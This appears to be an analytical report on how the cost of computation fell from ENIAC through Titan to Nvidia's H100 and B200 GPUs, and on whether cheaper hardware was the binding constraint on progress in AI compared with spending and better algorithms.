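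GPUs were also much faster than ordinary processors. One group ran its main solver 50 times faster on a GPU, but the complete calculation only 20 times faster, because parts of it stayed on the ordinary processor. Parts that took up about 3% of the original running time would be enough to cause that difference. If the GPU doubled the price of the computer, a 20-fold speedup would make each calculation ten times cheaper. Such speedups depend on how well the programmers had tuned the version for the ordinary processor. Niemeyer and Sung found that most programs ran about ten times faster on GPUs, and some gained more.

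GPUs designed for games were much slower at the 64-bit arithmetic scientists needed, because games do not need 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's GTX 280 had a peak of 933 GFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic but only 78 GFLOP/s in 64-bit. The lattice QCD groups did most of the work with shorter numbers, then used 64-bit arithmetic to calculate and correct the error. This gave 64-bit accuracy three to four times as fast as using 64-bit numbers throughout.

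Titan's chip therefore differed somewhat from a gaming chip. Nvidia had added 64-bit units for scientific customers. In Nvidia's specifications, the K20X's 64-bit peak is a third of its 32-bit peak. The K10, another card from the same generation, was faster in 32-bit arithmetic but only about a seventh as fast as the K20X in 64-bit. Titan still benefited from the game market, which had paid for much of the underlying design, but Nvidia kept part of the saving by charging much more for its professional cards than for similar gaming ones.

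Titan's GPUs also used much less electricity per operation than ordinary processors, but custom chips could match them. IBM's Blue Gene/Q did about 2.1 GFLOP/s per watt on Linpack in June 2012, almost exactly the same as Titan five months later, so the mass market's clearest contribution was a lower price.

### How far the causes overlap

The gains from ENIAC to Titan in device count, clock speed, price and energy overlap, so it would be wrong to multiply them all together. The 990 billion-fold gain in operations per joule and the 3.3 trillion-fold gain in speed per dollar measure much the same progress. Titan used about 140 million times less power per device than ENIAC and switched each device 7,320 times as often, and smaller transistors helped with both.

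The 170-fold reduction in transistor spacing since 1965 put 28,000 times as many transistors in the same area. If they had also become 170 times faster, as Dennard's rules imply, the cost per operation would have fallen almost five million-fold, which is about half of the total gain in orders of magnitude. This rough estimate of the contribution from shrinking is probably too high for speed, because it ignores the end of Dennard scaling. It also treats the price of finished silicon as constant, which could make it wrong in either direction.

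The other half includes the step from hand-wired tubes to printed circuits, better yields, larger wafers and the move to mass-market parts. Only the move to mass-market parts has even an approximate figure, about tenfold for PC processors and another tenfold for GPUs. If Titan had benefited fully from both, they would account for two of the 12.5 orders of magnitude. These gains are not separate from Moore's law. PC and game buyers paid for the factories that made smaller transistors, and they kept buying new machines because transistors kept getting cheaper.

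## Why operations became cheaper after 2012

Before 2012, operations became cheaper mainly because switching devices did. Since then, most of the gain has come from doing more arithmetic with each transistor. The table compares one of Titan's nodes, using 32-bit arithmetic, with an H100, using 16-bit arithmetic, because these are the natural choices for training an AI model on each. Both prices include a share of the server and network, and the ratios were calculated for this report.

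| | Titan node with K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in 2026 dollars | $7,300 | $45,000 | 6.2 |
| Transistors in the GPU | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11 |
| Clock speed (megahertz) | 732 | about 1,830 | 2.5 |
| Operations per clock cycle | 5,400 | 541,000 | 100 |
| Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | 3.94 | 990 | 250 |
| Peak speed per dollar (GFLOP/s) | 0.54 | 22 | 41 |

The price per transistor fell by a factor of 1.8, clock speed rose 2.5-fold, and the number of operations per transistor in each clock cycle rose ninefold. Multiplying these factors gives the 41-fold gain in speed per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, the extra operations per transistor account for 59% of the gain, faster clocks for 25% and cheaper transistors for 16%.

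### Splitting up the gain in speed

The increase in speed from the K20X to the H100 can be broken down into separate changes using Nvidia's specifications. The gains in the last column were calculated for this report.

| Chip and arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| K20X, ordinary units, 32-bit | 3.94 | |
| H100, ordinary units, 32-bit | 67 | 17 |
| H100, tensor cores, TF32 format | 495 | 7.4 |
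| H100, tensor cores, 16-bit | 990 | 2 |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit | 1,979 | 2 |
| H100, tensor cores, 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 2 |

More transistors and a faster clock produced the first gain. The second comes partly from tensor cores and partly from lower precision. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but the chip multiplies them with only about as many digits as 16-bit numbers have. Tensor cores add more speed when they work with shorter numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, where they do not shorten the numbers, they only double the H100's speed.

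The last row matters little in practice, since no one uses this form of sparsity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Nvidia's own account

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the same thousandfold gain differently in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions (mainly those that tensor cores carry out), 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity. Merritt's post on Nvidia's blog, *Heeding Huang's Law*, describes the result as a gain in inference, which means running a trained model.

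In a lecture published in June 2026 in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally extended the comparison to the B200 and put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years. The factor for number formats rose to 32 because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and the factor for manufacturing rose to 3. Dally also added a factor of 2 for size. The B200 joins two chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and has 208 billion transistors in total, according to Nvidia's slides from the Hot Chips engineering conference (2024). The second chip doubles the speed but also roughly doubles the cost of the silicon, so it does little to reduce the cost per operation.

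This is Nvidia's own account, and it gives most of the credit to Nvidia's designers rather than to TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Dally's factor for manufacturing is small partly because it counts only the gain in performance per watt, and leaves out the far larger number of transistors that better manufacturing let Nvidia put on a chip.

The other factors are approximate too. Dally counted two halvings of number length as a 16-fold gain, or fourfold each, but the H100's listed speed only doubles between 16 and 8 bits. A version of the slide from the National Academies gives a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency alongside the 5,000-fold gain in performance. The B200 must therefore use about four times as much power as the K20X, and the list has no separate factor for the extra power.

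### Why shorter numbers need much smaller multipliers

A chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other and adding up the results. Two 8-bit whole numbers produce 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of bits, while two 16-bit whole numbers produce 256. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter.

Floating-point numbers follow nearly the same rule. The chip multiplies only their digits and adds their exponents, and the addition takes little circuit area and energy. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits to multiply and a 16-bit number has 11, so the 32-bit multiplier handles 576 pairs of digits and the 16-bit one handles 121, a ratio of 4.8. Dally's figures for real circuits are close to this. In an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier took up 7,700 square micrometers and a 16-bit one took up 1,640, a ratio of 4.7. The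 energy per multiplication fell by a smaller factor, from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

Other parts of the chip benefit less from shorter numbers. A circuit that adds whole numbers handles each digit once, so halving the bits only halves its size. The memory that stores the numbers and the wires that carry them also shrink by half. Tensor cores usually add up their products in a longer format to limit rounding errors. These parts probably explain why the H100's speed doubles rather than quadruples when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

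### Why AI models tolerate rounding

Suppose a simulation tracks a temperature of 300 kelvins that should rise by 0.01 kelvins at each step. In the FP16 format, numbers near 300 are 0.25 apart. Adding 0.01 gives 300.01, which the chip rounds back to 300, so the simulated temperature never changes. With 64-bit numbers, it would rise by 10 kelvins after a thousand steps.

A language model is less sensitive to rounding because most of its outputs depend on sums of thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors in them cancel out. Training also uses random samples of text, each of which gives only a rough estimate of how the parameters should change, so a little rounding adds a small error to a larger one. The parameters don't need to have particular values, as long as the model makes good predictions.

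Training can still have the same problem as the temperature simulation, because each step changes the parameters only slightly. Developers therefore often multiply in 16-bit numbers but add these small changes to a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

Some simulations can also use short numbers. The Next Platform mentions the Ozaki method, which imitates 64-bit arithmetic on a chip's 8-bit units. It splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds the results. This takes many more operations, but it can still be faster on a chip whose 8-bit units are far faster than its 64-bit ones.

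AI developers can't keep halving the length of their numbers, since two more halvings would reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit. A 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values, and Dally calculated that rounding to a 4-bit whole number can cause an error of up to 33%. To make such numbers usable, Nvidia gives each small group of them a shared scale factor. A group of numbers around 0.001 and a group around 10 can then each use all 16 values for their own range.

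### Multiplying whole blocks of numbers

Besides doing arithmetic, a GPU uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to collect the numbers it needs. Dally put this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, whereas a single 16-bit multiplication and addition take only 1.5, so nearly all of the energy goes to overhead.

Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, spread the overhead over more work. Their first version multiplied two blocks of 4 × 4 numbers and added the result to a third block. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions from a single instruction. On Dally's figures, the energy per operation is:

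**One multiplication and one addition: (1.5 + 30) / 2 = 15.8 picojoules per operation**

**One 4 × 4 block: (110 + 30) / 128 = 1.1 picojoules per operation**

This 14-fold saving is close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. It lowers the purchase cost per operation as well as the electricity bill, because heat limits how many operations a chip can do per second.

Working in blocks also reduces the amount of data the chip has to move. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks uses each number four times, so the chip can fetch it once instead of four times. Later tensor cores handle larger blocks, and Dally put the overhead in Nvidia's 2026 chips at about 11%.

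Reducing overhead saves a smaller share of the energy when the numbers are longer, because the arithmetic itself uses more. If the arithmetic uses 30 picojoules and the overhead another 30, removing the overhead would only halve the total.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

The K20X belongs to the 28-nanometer generation of chips, which some analysts in the mid-2010s argued would be the last to make transistors cheaper. Smaller features required more exposures for each layer of a chip and, later, expensive machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. These analysts thought the price of a finished wafer was rising as fast as the number of transistors on it.

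Dally noted in the 2026 lecture that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28-nanometer and 4-nanometer generations. Wire spacing is a better measure than the generation names, which suggest that the features of the H100, a 4- or 5-nanometer chip, are about six times smaller. The closer spacing would fit eight or nine times as many transistors into the same area. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors on 561 square millimeters and the H100 has 80 billion on 814, so the actual increase in density was 7.8 times.

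Assuming equal yields, the cost per transistor would therefore have stayed the same if a wafer had become 7.8 times as expensive. Chip makers do not publish wafer prices, but outside analysts have estimated roughly $3,000 for a 28-nanometer wafer and $17,000 for a 5-nanometer one. By those estimates, a wafer became 5.7 times as expensive, so the cost per transistor would have fallen by 27% in about ten years. Halving every two years would have reduced it by 97%.

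Prices of finished hardware support this. Without adjusting for inflation, Titan cost about $730 per billion GPU transistors, while an H100 with its share of the server and network costs about $560 per billion, or 23% less. At $80,000, the top of the earlier estimate, a B200 would cost $385 per billion. These prices include profits, which have been very high at Nvidia during the AI boom. If Nvidia's profit margin rose between the K20X and the H100, the cost of making a transistor fell by more than the price did.

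Costs continued to fall after 28 nanometers, but very slowly. Design costs have also grown. Dally estimated that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years.

### GPU prices since 2007

One pair of chips may not be typical. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They used each chip's peak speed without sparsity, including tensor cores where it had them. Like Brown and Fogelson, they work at MIT FutureTech.

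The table shows how long each measure took to double. The doubling times for speed are theirs, as are the last row's figures per watt and per dollar. The others were calculated for this report from the growth rates they give, and those marked "about" are less exact.

| Arithmetic | Speed | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 years | about 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit | 1.7 years | about 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
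| 64-bit, chips with many 64-bit units | 2.1 years | about 2.4 years | about 3.5 years |
| 64-bit, chips with few 64-bit units | 3.8 years | 5.2 years | 14.4 years |

Chips' speed per dollar took longer to double than their speed because their prices rose by 14.8% a year. The prices of each year's fastest chips rose by 22.7% a year.

In 16-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, not adjusted for inflation. The 41-fold gain from Titan's node to the H100, which came out ten years later, equals 45% a year after adjusting for inflation. Inflation explains most of the difference between the two rates, so the two chips are fairly typical.

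The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest chips peaked with the H100 in 2022. Tensor cores take up chip space that could hold 64-bit units, and AI developers don't need 64 bits. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 in 64-bit arithmetic. AMD lists its chip at 78.6 teraFLOP/s, which implies about 1.25 teraFLOP/s for the B300, slightly slower than the K20X in Titan.

Del Sozzo and colleagues could find launch prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. Nvidia often announces no official price, and large customers negotiate their own. Epoch AI estimated slower growth in computation per dollar, 30% a year in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, using a wider range of hardware and counting tensor cores separately. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the cost of computation on GPUs fell by about 24% a year. A dollar therefore bought about 32% more computation each year,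 almost the same as the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit arithmetic.

They doubt that the trends will last, because several of the recent gains are hard to repeat. For example, Nvidia can get the gain from introducing tensor cores only once.

### When the decline slowed

Coyle and Hampton's record, which runs to 2022, shows that the growth of computation per dollar slowed sharply after 2015. On ordinary processors, their figures convert to annual growth rates of 57% from 2000 to 2005, 23% from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks. On one of them, which times single floating-point tasks, the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year. On the other three, computation per dollar grew by an average of about 9% a year.

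Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI developers may have raised the price of processors that are good at floating-point work. The pandemic also disrupted chip supplies, but the slowdown had begun before it.

Growth on GPUs also slowed, from 39% a year between 2006 and 2015 to 21% between 2015 and 2022. This series measures ordinary 32-bit speed, so it leaves out tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic, which produced much of the progress in those years. It is a good guide for programs that could use neither, but the rate of 41% a year is closer to what AI developers experienced.

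### Supercomputers for 64-bit work

The Next Platform has compared the prices of 64-bit supercomputers, starting with the Cray-1A of 1977, which cost $36.8 million in 2023 dollars. Reaching one teraFLOP/s would have taken 6,250 Cray-1As, costing $230 billion. Aurora, which Argonne National Laboratory received in 2023, cost about $100 per teraFLOP/s, but only because Intel wrote off $300 million of a $500 million contract after long delays.

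Apart from Aurora, the best value was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It cost about $600 million and has a peak of about 2.8 million teraFLOP/s, or roughly $210 per teraFLOP/s. Titan cost $3,590 per teraFLOP/s, so speed per dollar rose 17-fold in 12 years, or 26% a year, even before adjusting for inflation. The gain from Titan to the rented H100 was only four- to eightfold in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan uses AMD chips with many 64-bit units, so the H100's smaller gain reflects Nvidia's design and pricing choices as well as the limits of the technology.

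The Next Platform expects later machines to be worse value. It guesses that Discovery, which Oak Ridge is due to receive in 2028, will cost $4 billion. At its expected speed, that would be about $590 per teraFLOP/s, almost three times the figure for El Capitan. The estimate is rough, since neither the price nor the number of chips is public.

### Why chips run below their peak speed

A cheaper peak operation saves money only if the chip receives data fast enough to use it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its main memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Nvidia's first datacenter GPU, from 2007, could do 4.5 operations in the time it took to move one byte, while an H100 can do about 290.

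Whether that matters depends on how often a program reuses each number. Adding two long lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes for every addition, two for each input and two for the result. With a bandwidth of 3.4 trillion bytes per second, an H100 can do at most 0.57 trillion of these additions per second, or 0.06% of its peak.

Multiplying matrices is much better, because the number of operations grows faster than the amount of data:

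**operations per byte = 2n³ / 6n² = n / 3, for two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers**

With n = 300, the program does 100 operations per byte, so memory limits the H100 to about a third of its peak. Memory is no longer the limit with n = 3,000, when the program does 1,000 operations per byte. Even a language model that spends most of its time on large matrices has steps that do little arithmetic on each number, and the tensor cores are idle during those steps.

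Connections between chips are slower still. In Nvidia's own server, each H100 can send about 50 billion bytes per second to chips in other servers, 1/68 of its memory bandwidth. When several groups of chips train copies of a model on different data, they must regularly exchange their parameter changes. If a chip sends 20 billion bytes, the transfer takes 0.4 seconds, long enough for 4 × 10^14 operations at peak speed. Developers try to overlap the transfer with other calculations, but the chips sometimes still have to wait for it to finish.

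Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Dally's 2023 slides show that software improvements alone made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests over two and a half years. Owners who installed the new software got cheaper operations from chips they already owned.

### How much room is left

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, estimates how cheap operations could become with the current type of transistor. It starts from an H100, which can do about 10^18 operations a year per dollar of its purchase price. Its central estimate of the maximum is 10^23, which would be a further 100,000-fold gain.

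The estimate is based on energy. Physical limits on the circuits would allow about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. If electricity cost one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price the model assumes for today, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^8 joules:

**(5 × 10^15 operations per joule) × (3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar) ≈ 10^24 operations per dollar**

Spreading this over an assumed hardware life of ten years gives a maximum of 10^23 operations per dollar per year. The model allows for a maximum 100 times lower or higher, so the remaining gain could be between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold. It also assumes that progress slows as hardware approaches the maximum. Halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude, the growth rate is half what it would otherwise be.

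Part of the 100,000-fold gain comes from comparing different kinds of operation, because the starting point is the H100's 16-bit speed while the maximum is for 4-bit numbers. *GATE* assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. At equal precision, the gain is about 6,000-fold, including a factor of ten from cheaper electricity. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at its peak, and the 16-bit limit is about 3 × 10^14, so energy efficiency could improve about 200-fold.

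*GATE* acknowledges that other limits may apply before the energy limit does. Hardware prices are the most obvious one. Electricity makes up only about 5% of the cost of owning and renting out an H100, so even free electricity would barely change the cost of an operation. To get near the maximum, manufacturers would have to make chips thousands of times cheaper per operation, but the cost of a transistor is now falling only slowly.

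## What the fall in cost says about progress in AI

Brown and Fogelson priced 10^26 operations on three machines to support an argument about the history of AI. Developers need algorithms, training data, efficient hardware and money to buy it, and a shortage of one can make the others almost useless. According to MIT FutureTech, hardware efficiency was the scarce input, or binding constraint, on AI for most of the past 70 years. Hardware became efficient enough only in the last decade or so for developers to get the computation they needed by spending heavily.

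### Old ideas and slow machines

Many of the basic ideas are old. Shannon's 1948 paper showed that statistics could predict text and introduced entropy, the basis of the measures developers still use to score such predictions. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs, and by 1962 he was discussing networks with many layers. Researchers train such networks with backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the network's error. Backpropagation came into general use in the mid-1980s, but several people had found early versions long before.

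Researchers took decades to combine these ideas. In 1988 IBM built Candide, a statistical translation system that learned from Canadian parliamentary records. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman proposed predicting the next word with a neural network. That same year, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept neural networks "relatively small".

Brown and Fogelson accept that later ideas mattered but argue that faster hardware would have produced them sooner. Impressive results would have shown researchers which ideas were worth pursuing and attracted people and money to the field. Cheap hardware also produced the data. The text on the internet exists because a large part of the world's population could afford a computer.

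The ENIAC price is meant to show that early researchers could not have solved the problem by buying more of the hardware they had.

### What 10^26 operations would have required in 1946

Doing 10^26 operations in nine years would take about 700 trillion ENIACs. At 150 kilowatts each, they would draw about 10^20 watts.

That is about 600 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. At 1,800 square feet each, the machines would cover the planet's entire surface more than 200 times.

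The $9 billion trillion figure is only an extrapolation, because it assumes that each of 700 trillion ENIACs would cost as much as the only one the Army bought. Mass production would have made the early copies cheaper, and the world would then have run out of materials and electricity.

A more realistic test is what the largest budget of the time could have bought. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. That money would have bought and powered about 2,800 ENIACs, which would have done 3.9 × 10^14 operations in nine years. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, an image recognition model that Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained in 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 operations, about 1,200 times as many. So no government in the 1940s could have bought enough computation to train even a 2012 model, and this part of the argument holds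 up well.

### When smaller models became affordable

The argument is less convincing for the years just before 2012. The table gives new calculations of what the computation for four models would cost on hardware from different years, using Epoch AI's operation counts for the first three. The 1997 column uses Wikipedia's price of about $60,000 per GFLOP/s for clusters of personal computers and assumes they ran at that speed for three years without a break. It leaves out electricity, so the true costs would have been higher.

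| Model | Operations | ENIAC, 1946 | PC cluster, 1997 | Titan, 2012 | H100, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10^17 | $41 trillion | $300,000 | $56 | $0.49 |
| The original Transformer (2017) | 7.4 × 10^18 | $640 trillion | $4.7 million | $890 | $7.80 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | $27 million trillion | $200 billion | $37 million | $330,000 |
| Claude Opus, as assumed by MIT FutureTech | 10^26 | $9 billion trillion | $64 trillion | $12 billion | $105 million |

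In 1997, a well-funded laboratory could have paid for the arithmetic in AlexNet's final training run, fifteen years before anyone trained the network. The laboratory might still have been unable to produce AlexNet, because researchers need many failed attempts before a successful one, and the labeled photographs that AlexNet learned from came from the web.

The hardware of 1997 would have prevented anyone from training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By 2012 a large company could have afforded to train it, but nobody had yet invented the Transformer, the network design used by GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. The first Transformer would have cost less than $1,000 to train on Titan.

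Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, when researchers ran small experiments although much more computation was available. Epoch thought developers then realized that larger networks worked better and quickly used the spare computation. It was not confident in this explanation, but the explanation fits the prices above. Researchers in those years were held back partly by a lack of evidence that spending more would be worthwhile.

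### Did efficiency grow more than spending?

Brown and Fogelson also compare the growth of hardware efficiency with that of investment. They write that efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment between 1946 and 2012, and that investment has grown over 6 million times more than efficiency since then. In a footnote they give the rates they assumed for investment, 1.5 times a year before 2012 and 4.3 times a year after:

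**1946–2012: 1.5^66 = 419 billion**

**2012–2026: 4.3^14 = 739 million**

The figure of almost 2,000 comes from dividing the mistaken 719 trillion by 419 billion. Using the correct ratio of 719 billion gives 1.7. Before 2012, efficiency would then have grown by 51% a year and investment by 50%, so the two would have contributed about equally.

But these can't be growth rates for investment. A model's training compute, the number of operations its training takes, is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. If spending had grown 739 million-fold since 2012 and operations per dollar 114-fold, training compute would have grown 84 billion-fold. Growth of that size from AlexNet would put a 2026 model at 4 × 10^28 operations. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, is less than a fortieth of that.

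The post gives no source for the rates, but they match the growth of training compute in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covers 123 important models going back to 1952. In that dataset, training compute doubled every 21.3 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that, which is growth of 1.48 and 4.3 times a year. Fogelson also used this kind of series, correctly labelled as growth in compute budgets, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which uses a rate of 4.1 times a year.

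Training compute already includes the benefit of cheaper hardware, so that benefit has to come out before the rest can count as spending:

**growth in spending = growth in training compute / growth in operations per dollar**

The table applies this formula to the rates in the post. The last two rows are new calculations.

| | 1946–2012 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 419 billion-fold | 739 million-fold |
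| Growth in operations per dollar | 719 billion-fold | 114-fold |
| Growth in spending per model | 0.6-fold (a fall) | 6.5 million-fold |
| Share of compute growth from efficiency, in orders of magnitude | all of it | 23% |

The evidence from before 2012 therefore supports Brown and Fogelson's thesis more strongly than their own comparison did. Spending per model did not grow in that period, and cheaper hardware accounts for the whole increase in computation. After 2012, spending still accounts for most of the growth, but it grew about 57,000 times more than efficiency, which is less than the 6 million times they wrote.

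The early figure is rough because Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models from before 2010. Their range for the doubling time, 17 to 29 months, allows for anything from a 5,000-fold fall in spending to a 150-fold rise. Even if spending rose 150-fold, efficiency would account for 85% of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

The same data also shows that researchers were using little computation. On the trend line, a notable model took about 30,000 operations in 1952, or one minute of ENIAC's time, and 2 × 10^14 in 2010. At Titan's published cost, the 2010 model would have cost two cents. Researchers could have spent far more, so the flat spending does not prove that hardware alone held them back. Perhaps they saw no reason to spend more while the networks they could afford were unimpressive, as Brown and Fogelson suggest.

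### Where the growth has come from since 2012

More recent estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, track spending directly. They show the training compute of leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them growing 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a 43% annual gain in computation per dollar, close to the 40% from Titan to the H100. This gain would account for 22% of the growth in training compute, almost the same share as in the table.

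In a separate analysis of the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips used in training grew by 69% a year, the length of training runs by 53% and the speed of each chip by 41%. More chips and longer runs together account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Part of the rest also came from higher spending, since faster chips cost more.

Total budgets have grown at a similar pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This includes spending on both training models and running them for customers.

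Hardware has kept improving. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate uses purchase prices and peak speeds, so it does not reflect the rise in rental prices during 2026.

### Better algorithms and data

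How much a model learns depends on its algorithms and data as well as on the number of operations that hardware and spending allow. Researchers measure progress in algorithms and data by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs a third as much has the same effect as tripling the budget.

The estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates four- to eightfold, with wide margins of error, by comparing models within two generations of Meta's Llama family. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in 2026 and made a best guess of tenfold a year, but thought anything from twofold to fiftyfold was plausible.

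The highest figures come from counting only the models that reach each existing level of capability with the least computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, finds that this minimum falls 16- to 60-fold a year. This measures how fast later models catch up with earlier ones, and later models have an advantage because they can train on a stronger model's output. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

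The lowest figures come from experiments on small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* calculates that the computation required for models of this size fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2 with better use of data.

Gundlach also separated the effect of cheaper hardware from other causes in one case. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and in 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to fewer operations and a little over 2 to better use of the chips. However, the hardware figure is based on the H100's peak speed with sparsity, which training can't use. Without sparsity, cheaper hardware contributed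 a factor of about 5.5, which leaves about 4 for better use of the chips. Cheaper hardware then accounts for only about 40% of the saving, measured in orders of magnitude.

Gundlach, Fogelson and their colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the computation required by a factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier study estimated a factor of 22,000. The table combines the lower estimate with the growth in hardware efficiency and spending over the same 11 years. The hardware and spending figures and all the shares were calculated for this report, using growth rates of 40% a year for hardware efficiency and 4.3-fold a year for training compute.

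| Cause, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper operations | 41-fold | 15% |
| More spending per model | 225,000-fold | 51% |
| Better algorithms | 3,360-fold | 34% |

On these figures, algorithms contributed about twice as much as cheaper hardware. Using 22,000 instead would raise the share from algorithms to 38%. Epoch AI found a similar split in 2024, crediting about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale.

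### Did better algorithms depend on cheap computation?

Brown and Fogelson would reply that algorithms depended on computation too, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this. The team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run, and the team estimates that it was about 77-fold for runs at the scale of 2017.

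Most of the other inventions the team tested helped by the same modest factor at every scale, and together by less than tenfold. The team attributes 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the move to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. A developer limited to 10^16 operations would have gained perhaps 20-fold from all the algorithmic progress since 2012, less than from cheaper hardware.

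This also means that a researcher with a slow computer could easily have overlooked the Transformer, since its advantage would have been small. In an article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team similarly found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and test.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 3,360-fold figure comes from extending their trends to training runs many thousands of times larger, which Ho considers a heroic extrapolation. Second, scale can grow through higher spending as well as through cheaper hardware. Most of the increase in scale since 2012 came from spending, and companies were willing to spend because the algorithms had begun to work.

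Improvements in data are even harder to attribute to hardware alone. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, although DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient if efficiency had improved tenfold each year. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and partly generate with other models. Generating data takes computation, but people also write and check it, and their labor hasn't become trillions of times cheaper. Brown and Fogelson concede that paying people for the hours they spent filling the internet with text would have been extremely expensive.

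A constraint binds if relaxing it would have led to more progress when relaxing the others would not, and growth rates alone can't show which constraint that was. If a bakery's flour supply grows a hundredfold while its ovens only double in number, the bakery may still have been short of ovens all along. The strongest evidence for Brown and Fogelson is the absolute price. No one could have afforded a model like GPT-3 in the twentieth century with any algorithm known today. From about 2012 developers could afford one, and what they knew and were willing to spend mattered more.

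### Three scenarios for the next decade

Brown and Fogelson expect hardware to keep improving steadily, but doubt that spending can keep growing as it has. Extending the current trend, they calculate that the cost of training a leading model would exceed the world's economic output by 2040. At 3.5-fold a year from $105 million, it would pass today's output of about $130 trillion even sooner, in about 2037. They describe three ways the next decade could go:

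- Transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about dramatic and lasting economic growth, needs only a few more orders of magnitude of computation. Developers can get there with a last burst of spending if investors are willing to wait for their returns.
- Transformative AI is further away, but each improvement earns enough to pay for the next. Spending slows to match revenue and still drives progress faster than hardware alone could.
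- The next breakthrough is many orders of magnitude away, and larger models don't earn back their cost. Spending stalls, and developers have to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

When training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases a thousandfold in a little over four years. If spending stopped growing and hardware efficiency kept rising at 40% a year, the same increase would take about 20 years.

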